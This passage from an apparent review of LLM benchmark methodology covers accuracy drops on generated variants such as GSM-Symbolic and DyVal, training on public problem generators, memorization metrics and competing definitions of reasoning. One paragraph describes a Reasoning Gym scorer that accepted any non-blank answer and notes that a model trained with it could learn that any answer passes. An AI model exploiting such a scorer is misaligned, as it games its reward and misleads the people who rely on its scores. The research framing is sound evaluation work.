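Larger numbers probably account for part of the drop. For each question, the researchers added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the text, which roughly measures how many digits the model has to handle. Mira's problem, with 3, 8 and 5, gets 2.1, while a version with 37, 89 and 58 gets 5.3. The numbers in the GSM-Symbolic variants were clearly larger than those in the seed items, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had judged that the range of the numbers did not increase significantly.

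When Długosz and colleagues added this measure to the formula, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. But a result can lose its significance without changing much:

| Model | Odds ratio before | Odds ratio after |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-2b | 0.42 | 0.49 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no drop. On the formula's logarithmic scale, larger numbers in the altered problems account for about half of the effect in Phi-3.5-mini but only about a fifth in Gemma-2b, where most of the drop is still unexplained.

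The researchers also tried to identify causes by giving the eight models four other kinds of prompt. Two asked for solutions in ordinary language, one of them with separate headings for the given quantities and the quantity to find. The other two asked for a Python program, so that the computer did the arithmetic. The models responded differently:

- **Phi-2** still did worse on the variants with both ordinary-language prompts, but not when it wrote programs. With the simpler program prompt, it solved 63.0% of the seed items and 66.6% of the variants. This points to trouble with arithmetic.
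- **Gemma-2b** did worse with the plain ordinary-language prompt but not with the one that had headings. The researchers suggest that the model has difficulty keeping track of which number belongs to which object.
- **Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7B** did significantly worse only with the original prompt, and larger numbers had little effect on them there. The researchers could find no explanation for these two models except learned patterns.
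- **Llama-3-8B** often gave empty answers to the new ordinary-language prompts. It solved 55% of the seed items with the original prompt and 16% with the headings. The researchers suspect that following an unfamiliar format interfered with solving the problem.

The evidence for Phi-2 is the most convincing, because its drop was large and appeared with three different prompts. But writing a program might also keep a model from repeating a memorized solution, so the result doesn't rule out contamination. The other explanations are more speculative. The researchers retested only models whose drops had been significant, and drops selected that way tend to shrink in a second test, whatever the prompt. Gemma-2b solved only 12 of the 100 seed items with the headings, so its accuracy couldn't fall by much.

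The rerun also shows how much scores depend on details that papers often omit. Its scores differed from the published ones by up to 22 points on the seed items and 27 on the variants. Długosz and colleagues mainly suspect different model versions, since the original paper doesn't identify the exact ones. But the two largest differences involve models whose scores appear twice in the original table, so copying errors are at least as likely there. All 20 models are also small and old, so their results may not hold for current ones.

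### Average accuracy and all-variants-correct scoring

The size of a drop also depends on how researchers combine results across variants. Average accuracy gives credit for each variant a model solves, while stricter scoring, as in functional MATH, gives credit for a problem only if the model solves every variant. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each variant and its errors are independent, its average accuracy will be 80%, but it will solve all three variants of a problem only 51% of the time (0.8³).

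A model that finds the seed items and their variants equally easy would thus appear to drop 29 points if it got one attempt at each seed item but had to answer all three variants correctly. A fair comparison has to give the model three attempts at each seed item and require all three to be correct. This isn't possible at temperature zero, where repeated attempts barely differ.

All-correct scoring is still useful alongside the average, because comparing the two shows whether errors are concentrated in certain problems or scattered across variants. If the 80% model always solves four-fifths of the problems and always fails the rest, its all-correct score is also 80%. If it always solves half of the problems and has a 60% chance of solving each variant of the others, its all-correct score is 61%. Mirzadeh and colleagues' ideal reasoner would have the same score on both measures.

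*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google released in November 2026, applies strict scoring to current models. It has 544 prompts that most people find easy. For one prompt, a model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variations. The variations change such things as wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

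On a single try, the five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and all the prompts in a family, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra). Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once in four tries and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

The fall from 97% to 86% is smaller than independent errors would cause. If a family counts as solved only when all four prompts are right in all four runs, a model needs 16 correct answers. With 97% accuracy and independent errors, it would solve only 61% of families (0.97^16). A requirement of only four correct answers wouldn't fit the results, because a model that gets 4% of its answers wrong would then fail at most 16% of families, and the lowest-scoring of the five models failed 19.5%. The errors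 must therefore be concentrated in a minority of families. Yet all five models could solve every family at least some of the time, so no family is completely beyond their ability.

The exam provides less evidence about template matching than the other tests in this section. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where additional reasoning helped far less than it did with text. They also kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it in four tries. The scores therefore reflect easy questions that models are known to have trouble with, so models would probably do better on a random selection of easy questions.

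### A recommended analysis

The chance of detecting a real drop depends most on the number of templates, which researchers should choose before the test, based on the smallest drop they want to detect. Judging by the variation in Gemma2-9b-it's scores, about 310 templates with 10 variants each (3,100 variants in total) would give an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of 5 points. GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 variants but only 100 templates, and would have a less than 40% chance of detecting such a drop. Using more than about ten variants per template improves the chance very little.

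The variant gap is the average, over all templates, of the model's result on the seed item minus the share of variants it solved. If the model solves Mira's original problem and 8 of 10 variants, the difference for that template is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A 95% interval for the gap comes from drawing whole templates at random with replacement a few thousand times and recalculating the average each time. Results should include this interval even when it contains zero. A gap of 5 points with an interval from −1 to 11 is compatible with either no drop or a serious one, which readers can't tell from "not significant" alone.

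A mixed model is better when researchers also want to adjust for the size of the numbers or compare several language models at once. If they test each language model separately, they should correct for the number of tests. It is safer still to avoid a difference in number size from the start, by choosing ranges that include the original values and checking that the variants' numbers are about as large as those in the seed items.

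None of this separates contamination from added difficulty, because both lower scores on the variants. To separate them, researchers need to write a second group of seed items, keep them unpublished, and turn them into templates in the same way. If accuracy drops by 8 points between the published seed items and their variants, but by 3 points for the new ones, the variants are probably about 3 points harder, and familiarity with the published questions is the most likely source of the other 5. The 5-point difference also needs a confidence interval, which will be wider than the interval for either drop.

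Researchers should publish every answer along with the exact model version and prompt. Ivanova and colleagues had to work from overall scores because no results for individual questions were available. With those results, anyone could have noticed the repeated rows in the table.

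## When models have been trained on the generator

New seed items protect a test against familiarity with published questions, but not with the generator. Anyone, including the developers of the models being tested, can use a public generator to produce millions of practice problems with answer keys. A model trained on these problems will probably never have seen the exact items in a test, but it may have learned which solution structures the generator produces, how they are worded, and which answers are common.

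### New items with old structures

Zhu and colleagues defend DyVal, which builds problems from random graphs, with a theorem about duplicates. Take a tree with d levels and w branches per node, where each operation is one of k and each starting value one of n. The chance that two independently generated trees are identical is

P = 1 / (k^((w^(d−1) − 1)/(w − 1)) × n^(w^(d−1)))

The exponent of k is the number of operations in the tree, and the exponent of n is the number of starting values. In their example, k = 6, n = 10, d = 4 and w = 2, so the exponents are 7 and 8. That is the tree with about 28 trillion versions (6^7 × 10^8), and the chance of a duplicate is 1 in that number, or about 4 × 10^−14. (The paper puts it at around 10^−15, which is about 36 times too small.)

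Suppose a developer trains a model on a million such items, and a test has 500. The chance that even one test item appears in the training data is about 1 in 56,000. But there are only 6^7 = 279,936 ways to arrange the operations. If all are equally likely, each appears 3.6 times on average in the training data, and about 97% of the test items have an arrangement that appears there at least once.

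Having seen a problem's structure before helps a model more when the text doesn't state which operations to use. DyVal's sentences state every operation, so a familiar structure gives little advantage. In a word problem, much of the difficulty is in choosing the operations, and a model that recognizes the structure may not need to make that choice.

### Early experiments with DyVal and DARG

Researchers have also used both systems to generate training data. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama2-13B-chat on items from DyVal's seven tasks. Its accuracy rose on new items of the same difficulty, on harder ones, and on six existing benchmarks, including GSM8K. They suggest that the benchmarks resemble DyVal's items, since a GSM8K problem can be read as a tree with two or three levels. The model also improved at dynamic programming problems, which were not in the training data. But they compared it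 only with the original model, so practice at answering in the required format could explain part of the gain.

Zhang, Chen and Yang trained Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B either on problems from DARG, which alters the graphs of GSM8K problems, or on the same amount of original GSM8K data. The models trained on DARG's problems scored higher on a test that also consisted of DARG's problems. This shows that training on a generator raises scores on that generator, but not that it improves mathematics in general. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the solutions in the DARG training data, and these may have been better to learn from than GSM8K's.

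### Reasoning Gym

Generated problems suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library of more than 100 generators for this purpose, covering areas such as algebra, logic and games. They argue that the library removes concerns about memorization because no two problems are identical. This doesn't follow, because new problems can repeat the structures of earlier ones, as the DyVal calculation shows.

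To measure transfer, they trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on one category of tasks and tested it on others. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| Logic | Cognition | 11.6 | 24.9 |
| Logic | Games | 8.4 | 7.6 |
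| Games | ARC (grid patterns written as text) | 6.5 | 4.3 |

Stojanovski and colleagues take the large gains as strong evidence of transferable reasoning. But the gain in algebra after training on games is puzzling, because in a separate experiment such training raised accuracy on a held-out game only from 0% to 3.3%. Training on games may have taught the model something more basic, such as writing out its work or giving its answer in the format that the library's scoring programs expect. The training included a small reward for correct formatting.

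Training helped less on problems from outside the library. After training on the library's mathematical tasks, Qwen and a Llama model of similar size each gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, well within the margin of error. On MATH, Llama gained 1.1 points and Qwen gained 9.7, the only gain clearly larger than chance. A larger Qwen model had evidently memorized many MATH problems, so better recall might explain some of the smaller model's gain.

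### Larger collections of generators

Several groups have since built similar collections, such as SynLogic and Enigmata. *TRON* (2026) extends the approach to problems with images, with 520 generators. For *RLVE* (2025), Zeng, Ivison and colleagues wrote 400 generators by hand. Each generator produces harder problems once the model solves at least 90% of those at the current top level.

They randomly set aside 50 generators for testing and trained models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others. Accuracy on the unseen generators rose with each larger collection for all four models. A single generator can produce unlimited problems, so the variety of tasks must have mattered more than the number of problems. These gains can't come from learning one generator's structures, but some of the unseen tasks may have closely resembled training tasks, since the same team wrote them all.

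Some of the improvement also carried over to existing benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues began with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had nearly stopped improving on its original training data. Training it on all 400 generators raised its average score on six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 points. Continuing to train on the original data raised the average by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing.

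Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, found that transfer depends on which collection of generated problems is used. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an equal mix of educational web text and instruction and conversation data, either alone or with generated problems making up a fifth of the total. The model learned to reproduce correct answers rather than to earn rewards. Adding problems from Reasoning Gym raised its score on DROP, a reading test, from 33.1 to 39.2, but lowered its score on algorithmic tasks from BIG-Bench Hard from 43.6 to 40.7. Their own collection raised both scores, to 41.7 and 45.3, while SynLogic and a fourth collection slightly lowered both.

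Sileo and colleagues also audited the code of two rival collections and confirmed serious defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine of SynLogic's generators. One Reasoning Gym scorer gave full credit for any answer that wasn't blank. A model trained with that scorer could learn that any answer is acceptable, and it would get a perfect score on a test that used the same scorer. They caution that the audit isn't a fair comparison of quality, because they had corrected their own collection during development.

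Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) present the strongest case for distant transfer in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four types of logic puzzle, with no mathematics problems at this stage, then tested it on 100 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved 16% of them before the training and 36% after, counting a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts was right.

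The first 7 points of this gain came from imitating puzzle solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek Reasoner. After this stage, the trained model checked its work about four times per mathematics solution, up from 0.1. Reinforcement learning on the puzzles added 6 points, and an extra reward for unusual correct solutions added another 7. The model therefore seems to have learned general habits, such as checking, that help well beyond the puzzles. Most of its mathematical knowledge must have come from earlier training.

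A gain can also come from familiarity with a type of task. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, briefly trained each model on the benchmark before testing it. Each model trained on one question with its answer, then on the remaining questions without answers, where it was rewarded for matching its own most common answer. Before this training, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with additional reasoning training led the base model by an average of 27 points. Afterwards, the lead almost disappeared, although a version trained on solutions by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead.

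Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in familiarity. However, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the truncated MATH-500 problems word for word, and MATH-500 was one of the benchmarks. The short training may therefore have helped the base model recall memorized answers. Llama models showed a similar pattern, though, so recall probably isn't the whole explanation.

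### Knights and knaves

None of these experiments measures how much a model has memorized of the problems it trained on. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, did so with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out who is which. For example:

*Ann says that Ben is a knave. Ben says that they are both knights.*

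If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false and Ben would be a knight. But then his statement would be true, which would make Ann a knight as well. This is a contradiction, so Ann is a knight and Ben is a knave.

The generator gives each of N people a random statement and represents the puzzle as a logical formula:

(B₁ ⇔ S₁) ∧ (B₂ ⇔ S₂) ∧ … ∧ (B_N ⇔ S_N)

B₁ is true if the first person is a knight, and S₁ is that person's statement. The formula requires each person to be a knight exactly when their statement is true. A program tries all 2^N combinations of roles and keeps the puzzle only if exactly one combination works.

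Another program makes condition edits by replacing a statement, or part of one, so that the answer changes but the puzzle stays about as difficult. If Ben instead says that at least one of them is a knave, Ann becomes the knave and Ben the knight. The program can also make surface edits, such as using unusual names or changing the order of the statements.

Xie and colleagues define a memorization score:

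LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after an edit. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and solves the altered versions of 54 of those, the ratio is 54/90 = 0.6 and the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36. The score is high only when a model solves many puzzles but fails many of them after a slight edit.

A positive score does not prove memorization. A solver with an 80% chance of solving any puzzle, altered or not, would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 without having memorized anything. Testing for memorization therefore requires comparing the score on training puzzles with the score on new ones. The researchers did this and found that scores were generally higher on the training puzzles.

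Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini were usually trained on 1,000 puzzles with the same number of people. Some training sets included only the answers, while others also included the reasoning steps. After training, GPT-4o-mini solved nearly all the training puzzles with three or five people. For puzzles with eight people, memorization scores reached about 0.5. Edits to a puzzle's conditions caused more failures than most surface edits, so the models had not simply memorized the wording.

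Yet the models also got better at new puzzles. As training continued, the memorization score on the training puzzles rose, but the models failed a smaller share of their solved puzzles after an edit. Both can happen at once because the score is that share multiplied by accuracy. Suppose a model at first solves 40% of its training puzzles and fails 70% of those after an edit. Its score is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. If it later solves all of them and fails 50% after an edit, its score is 0.50. It has memorized more, but it also solves 50% of the puzzles both before and after an edit, up from 12%.

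Training on puzzles of one size usually improved accuracy on other sizes too. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers only, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Random guessing would solve 1 in 256. There are about 10^24 different puzzles of this size, so recalling particular puzzles can't explain the improvement.

Llama3-8B improved even when every training answer was wrong. Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the parts that were still right, since each wrong answer changed the roles of only some people, chosen at random. But if a wrong answer to a five-person puzzle was equally likely to change one, two, three, four or five roles, only 40% of the roles were right on average. It seems more likely that the model improved by learning what a complete answer looks like. GPT-4o-mini improved when no more than half of the training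 answers were wrong, but not when all of them were.

The study shows that memorizing and generalizing can increase together, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other. It does not show what the models learned. None of them reached 100% on new puzzles, and Xie and colleagues ask whether they had learned shortcut rules that work only for some puzzles. Testing on puzzles of other sizes can't settle this, because the same generator produces them all.

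### One kind of problem, two generators

An older experiment shows how a model can learn a generator's statistics instead of the logic. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, used simple logic problems in which the task is to determine whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and if–then rules. One generator picked the facts and rules at random, then computed which conclusions were true. The other first set which conclusions would be true, then picked facts and rules to match. Both could produce every problem of this type, but with different probabilities.

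The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on several hundred thousand problems. This was its accuracy on the problems that needed the most steps, in percent, where guessing gives about 50%:

| Training problems | Test problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rules chosen first | Rules chosen first | 95.5 |
| Rules chosen first | Answers chosen first | 57.3 |
| Answers chosen first | Answers chosen first | 99.0 |
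| Answers chosen first | Rules chosen first | 69.2 |
| Both kinds | Both kinds | 95.6 |
| Both kinds | Answers chosen first, with more alternative proofs | 55.2 |

The researchers showed that BERT was large enough for the task by setting its parameters by hand so that it solved every problem. When trained, it relied on statistical clues instead. For example, a conclusion is more likely to follow when a problem has more rules, so counting the rules works better than guessing, and removing this clue leaves many others.

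BERT answered without writing out any steps, so current models may not fail in the same way. But near-perfect scores on new items from one generator, or even two, don't guarantee that a model has learned the underlying method.

### Designing a test for trained models

One precaution is to hold out whole problem structures from training instead of single problems. Training problems might require multiplying and then adding, or adding and then subtracting, while only the test problems require multiplying and then subtracting, as Mira's does. A model then can't solve the test problems by reusing a complete solution plan it practised in training.

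Holding out structures at random offers little protection, however. In DyVal's example, each arrangement of seven operations has 35 neighbours that differ in a single operation. If a random 20% of arrangements are held out, about 28 of those 35 neighbours will still be in the training data on average. A better test holds out a whole group, such as every problem in which subtraction follows multiplication, or an entire type of task, as Zeng and colleagues did. Even then, a model could rely on the generator's usual wording or on clues such as the number of rules. This approach also works only if the test builder controls the training, which is rarely the case for commercial models.

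Keeping the generator private makes it much harder for developers to train on its output. But a private generator of knights-and-knaves puzzles would still produce problems much like those from public generators. Running a test reveals its items to any company that hosts the model, so every run needs new items. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. The scorer that accepted any answer had public code, so Sileo and colleagues could examine it. Builders of private tests can give outside reviewers access, or publish the code once the results are final.

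Public generators remain useful for comparing models that have not trained on them. *GlyphBench* (2026), for example, uses Reasoning Gym to test whether training on games, mathematics or code improves reasoning more broadly. The comparison would be misleading if one of the models had also trained on Reasoning Gym.

Testing a model on two different generators can show how much of a gain is specific to one of them. Suppose a model scores 40% on both generators A and B, then is trained on A and scores 90% on A and 45% on B. Its score rose 50 points on A but only 5 on B, so most of what it learned applies only to A. If it had scored 85% on B, most of the gain would have carried over, but the model could still be relying on clues that both generators share, as BERT did after training on both kinds of problem. The scores from before training are essential because B might be harder than A. If a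 model's training history is unknown, the builder can compare its results with those of models released before A became public.

Tests on human-written problems show whether a gain extends beyond generated text. The problems should be new, because a model may have memorized older ones, and the comparison should include a model that received the same amount of other training. Briefly training every model on the task, as Wang and Heckel did, also reduces differences in how familiar the models are with it. If a gain remains with these controls, practice with the generator's format can't explain it, though it could come from better working habits rather than a new method of reasoning. A failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because a model that has learned a sound procedure for knights and knaves puzzles has no particular reason to do better on unrelated problems.

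## What the results can show about reasoning

Researchers can disagree about what a drop in accuracy means even when the test items are sound, the drop is too large to be chance, and the model never trained on the generator. Some take the drop as evidence that the model matches patterns instead of reasoning. Others suspect most of the drop comes from how the test alters and scores the problems. Still others reject the choice between pattern matching and reasoning, because they think matching sufficiently abstract patterns is a way of reasoning.

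### The case for pattern matching

If changing an irrelevant detail changes a model's answer, the process that produced the answer depended on that detail. Someone who understands Mira's problem doesn't have to rethink it when her name becomes Tomasz. Mirzadeh and colleagues propose that a model instead searches for the closest match among its training examples. They accept that it can match abstract reasoning steps as well as words, but think this falls short of formal reasoning because the model doesn't properly understand the concepts. Their view can explain particular wrong answers, such as 185 kiwis, as well as lower scores.

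Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, looked for such matches in data they controlled. They trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions, covering most of the possible problems up to a certain size. The model then solved nearly all new problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones, even after training on written-out steps.

They also counted how often the training data contained the partial calculations that each test problem needed. In Mira's problem, 3 × 8 = 24 is one such calculation, and it is part of a longer one that ends in 19. These calculations appeared much more often in the training data for the problems that the model got right. For four-digit by two-digit multiplications, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one error in the working. A model that relied on its working should seldom reach the right answer after an error, so this model probably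 reached those answers another way.

The frequency result is weaker than it looks. Dziri and colleagues had no access to the models' internal activity and acknowledge that they could establish only correlations for the written steps. A solver with a sound procedure would show a similar correlation through practice, just as a student who has often multiplied by 7 makes fewer mistakes with it. The models are also old, and the newest is the original GPT-4. The method could still be useful for a current model with public training data.

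### The case against the tests

A fault in a test is more likely to widen the variant gap than to narrow it, because new variants have had less scrutiny than the seed items. People wrote and checked the seed items of the main benchmarks, and years of use have exposed many of the remaining faults. Larger numbers, ambiguous clauses and refusals also tend to widen the gap. In the rerun of GSM-Symbolic, only one of 20 drops remained significant after a correction for the number of statistical tests. In the audit of the kiwi test, the drop disappeared when the added clauses were limited to clearly irrelevant ones.

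Scoring can also exaggerate a loss. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, used a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When they deleted all the nouns from MNLI, a well-known benchmark of this kind, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the items. To compare models, they calculated how much of its above-chance accuracy each one kept:

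R = 100 × (accuracy after the edit − chance) / (accuracy before the edit − chance)

With three possible answers, chance is 33.3%, so a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 50% keeps 36% of its margin above chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept only 22% by its raw score, but 49% after a correction for its preference for one answer. Much of its apparent loss came from that preference, not from an inability to tell the items apart.

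These objections weaken the evidence from average score gaps more than the evidence from patterns of errors. Harder mathematics can explain why o1-mini solved fewer of the hard versions in MATH-Perturb, but not why nine of its 60 wrong answers matched the answers to the original problems.

### The case against the choice

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, argue that pattern matching is a key ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it. They replaced most of the content words in various texts with invented ones, kept the grammar, and asked models to translate the result into English. In one text, a sports article published on the day of the test, a player "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs", which Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly translated as 88 receptions for 884 yards. The model had never seen the article or the invented words,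 so it must have matched the sentence at a more abstract level.

The same could be true of word problems. A model that multiplies the first two numbers and subtracts the third will fail when Mira gives away a box, while a model with the more abstract pattern "convert everything to the same unit, then subtract what is gone" will succeed. On this view, the two models differ in how general their patterns are, and a condition edit measures that difference.

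Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas think people work in much the same way. Nearly all the adults they tested could define an even number, yet people often mistake numbers like 798 for odd ones. They suggest that people manage rigorous mathematics because numerals, notation and diagrams extend what a pattern-matching mind can do. A model's written working might help it in a similar way.

Their own example also shows a limit, since the translation turned the Steelers into the Giants and an underpaid player into one who had been "put on waivers". A plausible reconstruction is impressive when translating nonsense, but an arithmetic answer that merely fits the context is wrong. There is also a risk that no result could count against the theory, if every success counts as matching a sufficiently abstract pattern.

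Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, avoid this problem by giving pattern matching a boundary. They define it as swapping parts of a problem that training has shown to be interchangeable. Suppose a model has seen three versions of Mira's problem:

- 3 boxes of 8 pencils, 5 given away: 19 left
- 4 boxes of 6 pencils, 5 given away: 19 left
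- 4 boxes of 6 pencils, 7 given away: 17 left

Suppose one training problem shows that 3 boxes of 8 pencils hold 24 pencils, a second shows that 4 boxes of 6 also hold 24, and a third shows that giving away 7 pencils from 4 boxes of 6 leaves 17. The first two suggest that "3 boxes of 8" and "4 boxes of 6" are interchangeable. By swapping one for the other in the third problem, the model can work out that giving away 7 pencils from 3 boxes of 8 also leaves 17, without multiplying. The training data's coverage is the set of problems that can be reached from it by such swaps. A problem about 37 boxes of 89 pencils would be outside that coverage if no training problem showed what "37 boxes of 89" is interchangeable with.

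Chang and colleagues tested this with small models trained from scratch on artificial problems with 50 symbols. Accuracy rose with how often the training data had shown that two parts were interchangeable. Outside the coverage, it stayed at chance, 1 in 50. But the researchers had filled the tables behind the problems at random, so reasoning could not have predicted the missing entries. Multiplication, however, follows rules, and a model that knows them can solve problems outside its coverage, which would be evidence of more than pattern matching in this sense. Checking whether a model has done so requires its full training data, which developers of commercial models rarely release.

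### Competing definitions of reasoning

Part of the dispute is about what "reasoning" means. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. Requiring novelty excludes recall, but then whether a model is reasoning depends on what it saw in training and on how different a problem must be to count as new. For example, a model may have seen other problems of the same type as Mira's problem with a box given away, even if it never saw that exact text.

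Nwadike and colleagues treat reasoning as a search in which intermediate results determine both the next step and when to stop. A single pass through a language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can't carry out a search of unlimited length. A model can take as many steps as a problem needs if it writes down intermediate results.

This definition fits proofs and puzzles better than the problems in most generated tests. A solver that always multiplies and then subtracts can answer Mira's original problem without any search. Under this definition, many grade-school problems test reasoning only if the solver has to work out which operations to use.

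Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, surveys existing definitions and concludes that reasoning means thinking logically and systematically. Højer argues that language models don't do this, since their training rewards them for predicting text and nothing in it enforces logic. What looks like reasoning is a set of statistical regularities, for which Højer prefers the word "inference". The paper also proposes a way to measure them. If t is a change that preserves the logic of a text x, and κ is the model's set of probabilities for the next token, then

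distance(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

A model with ε = 0 would be completely unaffected by such changes.

Taken literally, this measure is too strict. If a correct solution begins with "Mira has", the solution to the renamed problem should begin with "Tomasz has", so the probabilities for the first word should change almost completely. Comparing final answers avoids this difficulty. The argument from training is also incomplete. Even if training doesn't guarantee that a model can reason, the model may still have learned to, since calculating is one way to predict the next number in a worked solution.

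| Source | What reasoning is | What a test has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | Logical steps towards a novel goal | Success on problems unlike those in training |
| Nwadike and colleagues | A search guided by intermediate results | Steps and a stopping point that suit the problem |
| Højer | Logical and systematic thinking | At most, stable answers under changes that preserve the logic |
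| Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas | Pattern matching, extended by aids such as notation | How general the patterns are |

A system can meet one definition of reasoning and fail another. A pocket calculator adds 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 equally well, so its answers are stable, but it follows a fixed procedure and doesn't search. A student who tries several approaches to a hard problem and sometimes makes mistakes is searching, but gives unstable answers. Researchers who say a model "can't reason" therefore have to specify which of these abilities they mean.

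### Whether new items remove the effect

If models do well on a benchmark only because they have memorized it, they should do badly on items they can't have seen. On newly written math problems in the style of GSM8K, some families of models did worse than on GSM8K itself, but the leading ones did hardly any worse. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis examined the question for sentence pairs, where models often keep much of their accuracy even when words that a human reader would need are deleted.

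They considered that models might recognise MNLI items even without the nouns, because the benchmark is old and widely available, or might rely on cues in the remaining words. The people who wrote MNLI often used words such as "not" or "never" in contradictions, so it can be possible to guess the answer from the second sentence alone. A simple program given only the second sentence got 54.3% right.

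To separate the explanations, the researchers built 368 items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Of these, 168 imitated MNLI's style and 148 avoided its best-known cues. When the researchers removed the nouns, each of the eight models kept more of its above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the items that avoided the cues (37% to 57%). When they instead kept only the nouns and verbs, which also removed the negations, all seven models tested this way kept more on the items that avoided the cues. Memory of the items can't explain either result, because the items were new.

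This experiment is the reverse of a variant test, because the suspicious result is that accuracy persists after the edit. Its lesson for generated tests is that new seed items rule out recall, but a model can still apply learned cues to items it has never seen. However, all eight models scored 93% to 98% on the complete items without the usual cues, so a model that relies on a shortcut when one is available may still be able to do the task without it.

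The new items also have weaknesses. Two language models wrote them, a human checked most of them only once, and the two styles differ in length as well as in cues.

### Whether the written steps are sound

Checking a model's steps gives more information than checking its answer. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write, check and complete proofs. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, uses a simple formal notation, so a program can check every step. The program ignores minor notation mistakes and finds the first real error. The strongest models did well on several basic tasks, but none solved the hardest ones.

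Models often planned a proof well but carried it out badly. In their own proofs, they also made faulty inferences that they rejected when shown the same inferences in isolation. A model that can reject a faulty inference has some grasp of the rule the inference breaks, so the bad proof shows that the model applies the rule unreliably, not that it lacks the rule. Neither "it reasons" nor "it only matches patterns" describes this behaviour well.

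Sound steps can be misleading too. A model could recall that the answer to Mira's problem is 19 and then write 3 × 8 = 24 and 24 − 5 = 19 to go with it. Nwadike and colleagues therefore want researchers to assess both the validity of written steps and their faithfulness, meaning whether they reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers can test faithfulness by changing the 24 in the model's working to 26 and letting the model continue. An answer of 21 would show that the model uses its working. An answer of 19 is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the working or corrected the mistake.

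Training models to write out their reasoning seems to make them less sensitive to edits. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave models questions about what characters in a story believe, including newly written versions of edits that GPT-3 had failed on. Reasoning models handled such changes better. De Haan and colleagues think the more plausible explanation is that these models find the correct solution more reliably, not that they have a new kind of reasoning. If so, a smaller variant gap in a newer model may only mean that it uses an existing ability more consistently.

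### What happens inside the models

Researchers who can see a model's internal activity can look for the reasoning process directly, but the results so far are hard to interpret. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared how Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, represents 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions. A single number calculated from the model's internal state separated the two groups almost perfectly, which might seem to distinguish reasoning from recall.

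However, a simple program that used only the words in the questions did nearly as well, scoring 0.991 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The internal signal may therefore reflect only the difference between mathematics problems and trivia questions. Nabi also found the signal in a version of the model with additional reinforcement learning, but its direction in the model's internal space had turned by roughly 63 degrees, so a detector built for one version of a model may not work on the next.

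Changing a model's internal activity is more informative than observing it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* does this with everyday questions, such as where a painting is after someone turns around. It examines attention heads, which control how much each earlier word influences the processing of later ones. Some heads responded mainly to the relation in a question, such as "north of" or "south of". Others responded mainly to content that shouldn't matter, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain. Switching off the second kind lowered accuracy more than switching off the first, and it also made the models' answers less like people's.

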